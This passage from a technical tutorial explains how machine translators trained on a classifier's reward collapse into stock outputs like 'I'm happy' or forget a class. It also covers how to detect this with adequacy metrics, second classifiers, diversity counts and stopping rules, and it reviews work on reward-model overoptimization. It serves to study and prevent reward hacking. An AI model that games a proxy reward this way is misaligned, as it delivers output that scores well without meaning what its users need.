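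One selection of this size would do limited damage, but repeated selections compound. As *BOND* (2024) points out, choosing the best of N samples from a best-of-N distribution is equivalent to choosing the best of N² from the original. Two full rounds with five samples therefore amount to picking the best of 25, and three rounds to picking the best of 125. The exaggerated holiday translation would go from 10% to 41% after one round, 93% after two and practically 100% after three.

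Even very rare sentences can win this way. In an earlier example, a generic system gave "I'm happy" a probability of 0.00004 as a translation of "Endlich Urlaub!" If nothing else scores higher with the classifier, its probability develops as follows:

| Full rounds of best-of-five | Equivalent to the best of | Probability of "I'm happy" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.004% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 125 | 0.5% |
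| 5 | 3,125 | 12% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 46% |
| 7 | 78,125 | 96% |

For most of this process, almost nothing seems to happen. Then the sentence takes over within two rounds.

These figures assume that after each round the model reproduces the selected samples perfectly. A real update makes only a small part of a round's change, so the table doesn't show how many passes over the tweets a collapse would take. But a real translator uses the same parameters for all tweets, so an update that makes "happy" more probable for one positive tweet tends to do so for hundreds of others. The model's output for a given tweet can therefore change more than it would from selection on that tweet alone.

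Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a generative model that repeatedly produces several samples, has one selected according to a reward, and trains only on the selected ones. They proved that the average reward rises to the maximum available at the start, while the variation in reward shrinks to zero. The increase in each round is at least proportional to the remaining variation, so a model whose samples differ a lot in reward changes fastest.

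The proof uses a softer selection rule than MO-Reinforce. It selects a sample with reward $r$ with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so a sample with a reward of 0.97 is only 1.2 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.79. MO-Reinforce always chooses the one with the higher reward. If the soft version converges to the highest reward, there is little reason to expect the strict version to stop before reaching it.

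If several outputs share the maximum reward, they all remain in the end state, in the same relative proportions as at the start. This fits the published translations, where "It's good!", "I'm happy" and "I'm grateful" were all still used for positive tweets.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the process on small photographs from ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the reward was an image classifier's probability for "airplane", the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, they rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class. This reward wasn't designed to favour any particular class, but the class shares still became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A translator with a confidence-like reward can lose variety in the same way, even if the reward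 wasn't designed to favour a particular phrase.

Adding real images to each round kept the shares roughly equal while the average reward still increased. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) says this only partly restores diversity and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards.

Collapse is also easier because MO-Reinforce, like plain Reinforce, makes the chosen sample more probable with every update, however low its reward. Suppose five translations of a negative tweet all sound positive, and the classifier assigns the correct label a probability of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20 respectively. Training reinforces the last translation because it scores highest, although the classifier would still label it incorrectly. The other four lose probability only because the chosen one gains some.

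RAFT's loss of variety on mathematics problems fits other results on reasoning in language models. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared training only on correct answers with training only on incorrect answers, where each update makes a wrong answer less probable. Training only on correct answers quickly reduced the variety of the model's output and shortened its responses, while variety stayed higher with incorrect answers only. Either method alone harmed the model's reasoning as training went on.

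Adding negative feedback doesn't always improve results. In one experiment by Xiong and colleagues, a Llama model reached an average accuracy of 24.2% when trained with Reinforce, which also learned from wrong answers, and 27.6% with the improved version of RAFT, which learned only from correct ones. They suggested that training a model to avoid wrong answers is unstable when the feedback is too coarse to show what was wrong with them. A classifier's probability for one label is similarly coarse, because it doesn't indicate which words in a translation misled the classifier.

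### Narrowing without any difference in reward

A model's output can become less varied even if every sample earns the same reward. Suppose only two translations are possible, each with a probability of 0.5, and both always earn a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, a Reinforce update raises the probability of the drawn translation to 0.73 and lowers the other's to 0.27. Each translation is equally likely to be drawn, so neither gains probability on average, but the distribution becomes less even whichever one is drawn. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, falls from 0.69 to 0.58 nats.

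*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. When every sample earns a reward of 1, the model's parameters don't change on average, but its expected entropy decreases with each update, as long as the entropy is concave along the path of the update. A single update can still raise the entropy, for instance by reinforcing a rare sample. The result also holds when every sample earns a reward of −1. In the two-translation example, the probability of the drawn translation would fall to 0.27 and that of the other would rise to 0.73, which is as lopsided as the split with a reward of 1.

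The output collapses because an average estimated from a few random samples is noisy, so reducing this noise should help. Huang and colleagues found that comparing each sample's reward with an average, as GRPO does, consistently slowed the loss of entropy, and training rewards ended up similar.

Choshen and colleagues measured this narrowing in machine translation in 2019. When they trained their translation model on BLEU, the average entropy of its next-word distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Training with a constant reward of 1 brought the model's BLEU score to 30.72, compared with 30.73 for the real reward.

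Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that a constant reward gave their model practically no gain in BLEU but still narrowed its predictions, more than doubling the average probability of its most likely word. They disputed the claim that Reinforce can only promote words already near the top of the model's list. Both sampling from a flattened distribution and subtracting an average reward moved more of the correct words out of the lowest ranks.

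Narrowing concentrates probability on translations that the generic system already prefers. Those are ordinary translations, so narrowing alone can't turn a holiday tweet into "I'm happy". It contributes to the collapse later, by making a stock sentence hard to replace. Once a translation has a probability of 0.9, all five samples are identical 59% of the time, and the selection step then has nothing to choose from.

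### When one class earns almost nothing

In the 2020 follow-up, Tebbifakhr and colleagues tested their shared translator on two source languages with two tasks each:

| Task | Labelled texts for adapting the translator | Test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish news topics | 100 for each of four topics | 4,000 |
| Spanish hate speech | 400 hateful, 400 non-hateful | 222 hateful, 278 non-hateful |
| Italian news topics | 100 for each of four topics | 4,000 |
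| Italian sentiment | 2,289 negative, 1,450 positive | 733 negative, 316 positive |

The news texts were the first sentences of stories on four topics: corporate/industrial, economics, government/social, and markets. The hate-speech and sentiment texts were tweets. Each task had its own English classifier, built on a multilingual version of BERT. The training data ranged from 9,000 tweets for hate speech to 1.6 million for sentiment.

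Tebbifakhr and colleagues put a marker for the task in front of each source text so that one translator could serve two classifiers. The same Italian sentence can then receive one translation for the topic classifier and another for the sentiment one. They also made two changes to MO-Reinforce.

The first change Tebbifakhr and colleagues made was to leave dropout on while the translator generated its five candidates. Dropout randomly switches off some of a neural network's units, and developers normally use it only during training, to prevent overfitting. With dropout on, each candidate comes from a slightly different network, which makes identical candidates less likely even if the model gives one translation a much higher probability than the others.

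The other change is reward normalisation. The size of an update is proportional to the reward, so texts that the classifier finds easy have the most influence on the translator. To counteract this, Tebbifakhr and colleagues subtracted the average reward of the five samples and added a small constant, $\alpha$:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \Delta_{\text{best}} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\Delta_k + \alpha$$

They tried several values of $\alpha$ on development data and settled on 0.1. Three invented cases illustrate the effect:

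| Rewards of the five samples | Best | Average | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.97, four at 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Five zeros | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

A text now counts most when its samples differ in quality, because the model can learn from choosing between them. The weight of an easy text, where every sample does well, drops from 0.99 to 0.12, while the weight of a text where every sample fails rises from 0 to 0.10.

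In that last case, where all five translations fail, the update still makes one of them more probable. The normalised reward can never fall below 0.1, since the best of five is never worse than their average. Subtracting an average usually lets a method make bad samples less probable, but MO-Reinforce has already discarded them. Normalisation therefore changes how much each text counts, but the updates remain positive-only.

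### Results with one translator per language

The table gives the F1 scores when a single translator served both tasks in a language. The first three rows are for comparison.

| System | Spanish news topics | Spanish hate speech | Italian news topics | Italian sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic system | 82.58 | 54.49 | 75.43 | 51.89 |
| No translation, classifier for the source language | 84.86 | 75.29 | 73.24 | 64.06 |
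| Separate MO-Reinforce translator for each task | 88.36 | 64.24 | 76.86 | 70.27 |
| Shared translator, larger dataset sampled more often | 86.18 | 62.93 | 10.83 | 70.11 |
| Shared translator, datasets sampled equally | 86.45 | 55.07 | 68.26 | 68.01 |
| Shared, with normalisation | 86.98 | 66.52 | 75.11 | 66.70 |
| Shared, with dropout | 87.73 | 77.56 | 80.31 | 68.98 |
| Shared, with both | 90.13 | 77.08 | 80.90 | 66.73 |

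The macro F1 of 10.83 for Italian news is barely better than a constant answer. A classifier that gave every story in this test set the same topic would score between 9.7 and 10.5, depending on the topic. The Italian sentiment data was more than nine times as large as the news data, so most updates came from sentiment tweets, and these updates may also have changed the translations of news stories. If a story about bond prices comes out as something like "I'm sorry", the topic classifier can't tell what the story was about. This explanation is more likely than the one given by Tebbifakhr and colleagues, who said the news task got too little training, because that would have left the score near the generic system's 75.43.

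Dropout made the biggest difference. It raised three of the four scores well above those of the shared translators with neither dropout nor normalisation, and all four were higher than the scores from classifying the untranslated text. Adding normalisation raised the news scores further, but lowered the hate-speech score slightly and the Italian sentiment score by 2.25 points.

### How a translator forgot hate speech

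Tebbifakhr and colleagues also applied the two changes to separate translators, one for each task:

| Separate translator for each task | Spanish news topics | Spanish hate speech | Italian news topics | Italian sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Reinforce | 88.36 | 64.24 | 76.86 | 70.27 |
| With dropout | 89.91 | 35.73 | 81.87 | 65.67 |
| With dropout and normalisation | 88.55 | 78.33 | 81.22 | 70.97 |

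With dropout alone, the hate-speech score fell from 64.24 to 35.73. This number is exactly what a system gets if it answers "non-hateful" for every tweet. For the non-hateful class, its precision would be 278/500, or 0.556, and its recall would be 1. For the hateful class, it would find nothing and its F1 would be zero. The macro F1 is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2 \times 0.556 \times 1}{0.556 + 1} + 0\right) = 0.3573$$

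Tebbifakhr and colleagues called this catastrophic forgetting and attributed it to the rewards. Before any adaptation, the English classifier was strongly biased towards the non-hateful label on translated tweets, so most non-hateful tweets received high rewards and most hateful ones received rewards near zero. A tweet with a reward of 0.95 has nearly fifty times as much influence on the model as one with a reward of 0.02. Training therefore taught the translator to produce harmless English, and because it uses the same parameters for every tweet, it did so for hateful tweets as well. The rewards for hateful tweets then stayed near zero, so training could not recover the hateful class.

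The damage seems to have happened early. Tebbifakhr and colleagues trained for 50 passes over the data and kept the version with the best F1 on a development set of 500 hateful and 500 non-hateful tweets, where giving every tweet the same label scores 33.3. If any version had clearly beaten that score, they would have selected it.

Unequal rewards can't be the whole explanation. The translator without dropout used the same classifier and tweets, and it scored 64.24. The shared Spanish translator with dropout and no normalisation scored 77.56. Dropout may have sped up learning on the non-hateful tweets, which could earn rewards, and the news stories may have kept the shared translator from settling on one kind of output. Chance may also have contributed, since a small difference early in training can decide whether a class disappears from the output.

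Normalisation raised the score to 78.33. It reduces the influence of the easy non-hateful tweets and gives every hateful tweet some weight, even when all five of its translations fail. Reinforcing a failed translation may help indirectly by making it harder for updates from other tweets to overwrite the model's current translation of that tweet. A later sample then still has a chance of sounding hateful enough to earn a real reward.

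The recovery from 35.73 is far too large to be explained by which 500 tweets were in the test set. The lead over the Spanish classifier that reads the original tweets, which scored 75.29, is only about 3 points. A score near 78 on 500 tweets has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so that lead isn't firm evidence that translating helped. For Italian sentiment, the two changes together gained 0.70 points over the original method on 1,049 tweets, which could easily be due to chance.

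Forgetting a class keeps the reward low, whereas losing content doesn't reduce it. Answering "non-hateful" for every tweet earns an average reward of at most 0.5 on a balanced training set, while a translator that separated the classes could earn nearly 1. Forgetting therefore means that training got stuck far below the best possible reward, and it shows up immediately in the F1 score on held-out tweets. F1 can keep rising while content is being lost.

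The outputs in the 2020 study confirm that the two problems are separate. Dropout and normalisation helped the translators keep their classes apart, but Tebbifakhr and colleagues still found the translations inadequate and shorter than the generic system's. They reported outputs such as "The company." for corporate news and "I'm very happy." for positive tweets. Even with both changes, the source text affected the reward only through its label.

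## Measuring what the translations have lost

The reward can rise while the translation loses content, so anyone who trains a translator on a classifier has to measure content separately. One score isn't enough, since an output like "I'm happy" is fluent and clearly positive, and would pass tests of fluency and sentiment even if it left out most of the source sentence.

Six invented German tweets are enough to try out a full set of tests:

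| German tweet | Label, topic | Human reference | Faithful system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endlich am Meer, das Wasser ist herrlich warm. | positive, travel | Finally at the sea, the water is wonderfully warm. | Finally at the sea, the water is beautifully warm. |
| Der Zug hat schon wieder zwei Stunden Verspätung. | negative, travel | The train is two hours late again. | The train is two hours late yet again. |
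| Was für ein Tor in der letzten Minute! | positive, sport | What a goal in the last minute! | What a goal in the final minute! |
| Wir haben das Finale im Elfmeterschießen verloren. | negative, sport | We lost the final on penalties. | We lost the final on penalties. |
| Die neue Bäckerei macht das beste Brot der Stadt. | positive, food | The new bakery makes the best bread in town. | The new bakery makes the best bread in the city. |
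| Toll, die Pizza kam kalt und ohne Käse. | negative, food | Great, the pizza came cold and without cheese. | Great, the pizza arrived cold and without cheese. |

A second, collapsed system translates every positive tweet as "I'm happy." and every negative one as "I'm sorry."

### Adequacy: references, learned metrics and human raters

The easiest test of adequacy to run is overlap with a reference. Ignoring punctuation, 42 of the faithful system's 48 words occur in the references, as do 32 of its 42 two-word sequences, 25 of 36 three-word sequences and 18 of 30 four-word sequences. This gives a BLEU score of 72.6, while the collapsed system scores zero. BLEU therefore detects a complete collapse easily, as it did in the 2019 experiment. It is much worse at detecting a small but serious error. In the pizza tweet, writing "warm" for "cold" would lower the score exactly as much as writing "arrived"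 for "came".

Learned metrics are neural networks trained to predict human quality ratings. COMET compares the translation with both the source and a reference. A variant, COMETKiwi, needs only the source, which makes it a form of quality estimation. MetricX, from Google, comes in versions with and without a reference. Its training data includes ratings from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and error scores from 0 to 25, where lower is better (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025). MetricX uses the 0–25 scale, so a lower score indicates a better translation, the opposite of COMET.

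The main source of evidence on these metrics is WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which compares them with human ratings every year. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, reported these averages for 14 language pairs:

| Metric | Information it uses besides the translation | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single texts |
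|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| chrF (overlap of character sequences) | reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | source, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | source, reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, without reference | source | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | source | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted for a score | source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
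| Sentinel-cand | nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | source, but not the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Agreement on systems measures how closely the metric and human ratings match in their statistical confidence that one translation system is better than another. Agreement on single texts is the share of pairs of translations of the same text that the metric ranks the same way as the human raters, counting ties.

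The organisers withhold information from the two Sentinel metrics. Sentinel-src doesn't use the translation, so it can't tell two systems apart, and its score of 0.509 is what a metric gets with no relevant information. COMETKiwi-22 ranked systems hardly any better, partly because some of them had been tuned on metrics of this kind. With those systems excluded, COMET-22 rose to 0.770, but COMETKiwi-22 only to 0.551. Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to judge a system by any metric used in its training. The test texts were also longer and harder than in earlier years, and the organisers haven't fully explained why simple overlap metrics did so well on them.

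Sentinel-cand is more worrying for this purpose. It rates a translation without the source or a reference, yet its scores still agreed with the human ratings slightly more than COMETKiwi-22's did. This is possible because ordinary systems that write well usually also translate accurately. Training on a classifier's reward breaks that connection. A metric that relies on the connection could give "I'm happy" a good score, and special test sets at WMT showed that current metrics can give high scores to fluent text with irrelevant content.

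Metrics also miss some complete failures. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics and a second human rater could identify translations that human raters had scored below 10 out of 100. For English–Serbian, where a common failure was output in the wrong script, the second rater achieved an F1 of 86%. COMETKiwi-22 reached 55%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%, even though the best threshold for each metric was chosen on the same data.

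Using more than one metric helps, because metrics often disagree. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the correlations between pairs of metrics on Czech–German paragraphs ranged from 0.40 to 0.73. A guide to what counts as a large difference comes from WMT25, where a gap of 3.0 BLEU points or 0.017 COMET-22 points between two systems corresponded to a significant difference in human ratings with about 80% confidence. These figures come from ordinary translation systems and may not hold for one optimised for a classifier.

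Human raters remain the best check. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), experts mark each error and its type. A minor error usually counts as one point and a major error as five. In ESA (Error Span Annotation), raters mark errors without classifying them by type, but also give an overall score from 0 to 100. This score matters for collapsed output because the MQM penalty can be too small. If a rater counts everything missing from "I'm happy" as one major omission, the penalty is five points, the same as for a single major mistranslation in an otherwise complete text.

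Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested a version that shows raters several translations of the same text side by side. It also defines the scale more precisely, with 0 to 20 for translations that violate the meaning or leave out large portions and 85 to 100 for those that transfer the meaning completely in natural language. In an English–Japanese test with professional translators, showing three translations instead of one reduced the time per translation from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. At this speed, one person can rate 100 tweets from two systems in about three hours. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 to 17 points. A single rating is still far too unreliable to trust, but averages over a hundred tweets are much steadier. Translations scored consistently but very slightly lower when a better one was on the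 screen.

The next WMT results are due at the WMT (2026) conference in November. In this round, WMT will judge metrics by their agreement with contrastive ESA scores. Any references will be machine translations that people have corrected, or that a program has selected and reviewed. Overlap scores against such references may favour systems similar to those that produced the references.

### Why "I'm happy" passes a fluency test

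Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ words, counting the end of the text as a word, it is

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)^{-1/T}$$

A language model might give "I'm" a probability of 0.03 at the start of a tweet, then "happy" 0.05 and stopping 0.4. The product is 0.0006 and the perplexity is about 12. For "We lost the final on penalties", the six words might have probabilities of 0.01, 0.005, 0.3, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3, and stopping 0.3, which gives a perplexity of about 20. By this measure, the stock sentence "I'm happy" is better English because it uses common words in a common order. Any specific content, such as a lost final, makes a text less predictable.

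Perplexity is worth measuring because high values reveal garbled output, including nonsense that happens to score well with the classifier. The right comparison is with the perplexity of real English tweets, since unusually low values can be a sign of collapse.

Human fluency ratings also miss this loss of meaning. To measure fluency separately from adequacy, raters must judge the English without seeing the source, and "I'm happy" is good English.

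### Counting outputs and checking each class

The quickest tests for collapse look for repeated outputs and need neither a reference nor a second model. Given six tweets, the faithful system produces six distinct translations and the collapsed system produces two. On a larger test set, it also helps to measure the share of tweets that receive the most frequent output, because a translator can use hundreds of different sentences and still give half the tweets the same one. An exact count can miss a collapse if the outputs vary slightly, as with "I'm happy!" and "I'm so happy", so it makes sense to ignore punctuation and read the most common outputs.

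The German tweets total 48 words, as do the faithful translations. The collapsed translations total 12, a length ratio of 0.25. Normal ratios depend on the languages, so the natural baseline is the generic system's ratio on the same texts. The length ratio alone would not detect a translator that pads its output with cheerful filler.

Per-class F1 shows whether a translator has stopped producing one of the labels, as happened with Spanish hate speech in 2020. It does not detect the collapsed system, because that system keeps the two classes perfectly separate.

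### Rescoring with a classifier that had no part in training

A translator may have learned the peculiarities of one classifier instead of expressing the sentiment more clearly. The evaluator can test for this by running a second sentiment classifier on the same translations, whose source texts must be new to the translator. The second classifier should differ from the first in both architecture and training data, since two classifiers trained on the same tweets are likely to share mistakes. If the gain disappears with the second classifier, the translator has mostly learned the first one's peculiarities. People can label the translations instead, which is slower but avoids errors that automatic classifiers share.

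This test can't detect collapse, because any competent sentiment classifier will label "I'm happy" as positive.

### Running a second task on the same translations

Topic labelling tests whether information other than sentiment has survived. With three equally common topics, identifying a tweet's topic takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The collapsed output carries at most one bit, so no classifier can reliably identify the topic from it. In this example it carries no information about the topic, because "I'm happy" and "I'm sorry" are each the translation of one tweet about travel, one about sport and one about food. A classifier that assigns one topic to each sentence will label two of the six tweets correctly.

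The second task has to be reasonably independent of the first. If nearly all complaints were about trains, a topic classifier could predict "travel" from "I'm sorry" and appear to do well. A useful baseline is therefore the best topic score achievable from the sentiment label alone. Even a good topic score doesn't rule out other losses, since "Happy holiday!" preserves the topic of a travel tweet and little else.

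Here are all the scores for the six tweets. BLEU, length, the number of distinct outputs and the collapsed system's topic score can be derived from the texts, and the rest are invented.

| Test | Faithful system | Collapsed system |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 72.6 | 0 |
| MetricX (0 is best, 25 is worst) | 1.8 | 17.5 |
| MQM penalty per tweet | 0 | 5 |
| ESA rating, with the source | 93 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 25 | 12 |
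| Fluency rating, without the source (0–100) | 92 | 97 |
| Distinct outputs | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Length relative to the source | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Average reward, training classifier | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| F1 for positive and negative, training classifier | 0.86, 0.80 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Average probability of the correct label, second classifier | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| F1 for positive and negative, second classifier | 0.86, 0.80 | 1.00, 1.00 |
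| Correct topic labels | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The collapsed system does better on both fluency tests and on every sentiment test. Its advantage in average probability shrinks from 0.17 to 0.04 with the second classifier, which gives a lower probability that "I'm sorry" is negative and not just polite. The gain in F1 is real, because both classifiers scored "Great" in the pizza tweet as literal praise, while the collapsed translator had detected the sarcasm in the German. If the result held up on more than six tweets, someone who needs only the sentiment would be right to prefer the collapsed system.

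### How independent quality changes as the reward rises

These tests compare finished systems. Running them repeatedly during training produces a curve of independently measured quality against the amount of optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports such curves for language models that answer written instructions.

The reward for these models usually comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Checking every stage of training with real people would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy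 and scored its answers with the gold model.

As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, two formulas fitted the gold score $R$, one for choosing the best of $n$ answers and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

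The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. At $d = 5$, or 25 nats, the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

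Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies hardly did better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe with one method is a poor guide to what is safe with the other.

The fall in the gold score requires something other than random error in the proxy, such as an error that grows as the answers become more unusual. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then, as the proxy's score increases, the gold score keeps rising, by half as much on average.

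The comparison with translation works best for the sentiment label. The training classifier and a second classifier both measure the same sentiment imperfectly, so the second classifier's F1 may well rise and then fall as the reward increases. The proxies in these experiments were trained on the gold model's choices, but a sentiment classifier is not trained to recognise faithful translations. There is therefore little reason to expect a long initial rise in adequacy, and it may fall from the start.

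*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the independent measure, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

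Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to the picture. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, further optimisation brings no more real improvement, because the data can't support finer distinctions between answers. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The fit remained good after they added noise that changed a third of the labels. (A curve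 in plain $\ln M$ did almost as well for that proxy, at 99.0%.)

More data helps very slowly on this account. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. The formula also lets a developer set the permitted divergence according to the data, whereas earlier work had mostly taken the proxy as given. It doesn't supply a number for a translator, however, so a developer still has to measure the curve. The sentiment classifier learned from labelled tweets, not comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model with reinforcement learning. They leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

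### Do translation metrics predict whether the task succeeds?

*Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an adequacy metric can also show which translations a downstream program will handle correctly. It used three tasks: turning questions about flights into database queries, finding answers in a paragraph, and tracking what a customer wants in a conversation.

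The researchers used only examples that an English program handled correctly in the original English. They then gave the program machine translations of the same examples from other languages, and counted a translation as a breakdown if the program failed on it. A metric predicted a breakdown when its score fell below a threshold chosen on separate data. They scored these predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses.

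| Metric | Flight queries | Question answering | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| chrF | 0.234 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| COMET-DA | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| UniTE (another learned metric) | 0.225 | 0.012 | 0.262 |
| COMET-QE-DA (no reference) | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| Majority vote of the best three | 0.251 | 0.168 | 0.248 |

No metric's correlation exceeded 0.3, and Moghe and colleagues consider correlations below that level negligible. One Chinese request for a United Airlines flight lost the airline's name in translation, yet the translation got a COMET-DA score of 0.51, well above the acceptance threshold of −0.028. A correct translation of another request scored −0.1, which is below the threshold. Depending on the task, between 49% and 73% of the translations that COMET-DA wrongly rejected contained no error. These often just used different words from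 the reference.

Different errors also mattered in different tasks. Clumsy grammar did little harm to flight queries but caused mistakes in question answering. In conversations, leaving out pleasantries made no difference, but "Lester" for "Leicester" sent the customer to the wrong place. The best thresholds varied so much between tasks and languages that a value from one project can't be reused in another.

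The downstream programs are partly responsible. In a manual check, the query program itself caused a quarter of the errors, for instance because it didn't treat "direct" as "nonstop". The tasks also required exact answers, so small slips counted as failures. The metrics are also several years old. The WMT25 results give no reason to assume that newer ones are much better on single texts, but those results measure agreement with human raters, and a current metric might still predict task failures better than these did.

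All of these translations came from ordinary systems. Training on the classifier's reward can further weaken the relationship between adequacy and the task score, or reverse it, since the collapsed system gets its worst adequacy scores on tweets that the classifier labels perfectly. Neither measure can therefore replace the other.

### When to stop training

A developer can turn these measurements into a stopping rule:

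1. Before training, set aside two groups of labelled source texts, one for monitoring and one for a final test. Score the generic system on the monitoring texts with every automatic test.
2. Set limits on how far adequacy, length, variety, the second task's score and each class's F1 may fall below the generic system's values.
3. Save the model at short intervals and rescore it each time. Stop at the first version that crosses any limit.
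4. Of the earlier versions, including the generic system, keep the one with the highest F1 from the second classifier.
5. Compare that version with the generic system on the final test texts, and have people rate about 100 translations from each. If the gain in F1 could be due to chance, or the ratings have dropped too far, use the generic system.

The intervals between measurements need to be short because a stock sentence can come to dominate the translations within a few rounds of selection. The final test needs fresh texts, since the best of many versions will score misleadingly well on the texts used to choose it.

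In the following invented run, the developer allows COMET-22 to fall by 0.017, topic accuracy by 3 points and the length ratio by 0.15, and requires at least 95% distinct outputs. The F1 scores for both classes stay within their limits.

| Version | Average reward | F1, second classifier | COMET-22 | Topic accuracy | Length ratio | Distinct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.82 | 81.0 | 0.780 | 84% | 1.00 | 99% |
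| 1 | 0.84 | 82.0 | 0.782 | 84% | 0.98 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 83.1 | 0.771 | 83% | 0.93 | 97% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 83.5 | 0.702 | 76% | 0.71 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 83.4 | 0.412 | 41% | 0.33 | 15% |

Training stops at version 3 because it crosses all four limits, and the developer keeps version 2. Version 3's F1 is 0.4 points higher, but on 500 tweets that is a difference of about two tweets. Version 4 is included only to show what would have happened if training had continued. The developer would have chosen it if they had looked only at the reward.

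Noise will trigger limits that are too tight. On 500 tweets, a 3-point drop in topic accuracy is 15 tweets. If 40 tweets switched between right and wrong, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about six, so a drop of 15 is probably real. A limit of 1 point, or five tweets, would stop many harmless runs.

The limits should also match the translation's purpose. If no person or other program will use the English text, the developer can drop the limits on adequacy, length, variety and topic, but still needs the second classifier and the F1 score for each class.

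## Adding a reward for meaning

A developer who measures adequacy during training can stop before the translations lose too much meaning. The developer can also make adequacy part of the reward, so that a translation gets a low reward if the classifier labels it correctly but it leaves out the source's meaning. The most direct method requires a human reference translation for every training text. The reward for meaning, $R_1$, is the translation's BLEU score against that reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier reward is now called $R_2$.

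A single sentence often shares no four-word sequence with its reference, which would make its BLEU score zero even if most of its words matched. Developers therefore smooth the score, for instance by adding one to the counts of matching sequences. Training also requires a single number for each translation, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ have to be combined.

### Sum, product, harmonic mean or minimum

Here are three invented translations of one source text. A faithful translation has a BLEU score of 0.25 and a classifier probability of 0.90. An exaggerated one, which keeps most of the content but adds some enthusiasm, has scores of 0.22 and 0.99. A slogan, something like "I'm happy", has scores of 0.02 and 0.99.

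| Combined reward | Faithful | Exaggerated | Slogan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, $(R_1 + R_2)/2$ | 0.575 | 0.605 | 0.505 |
| Product, $R_1 R_2$ | 0.225 | 0.218 | 0.020 |
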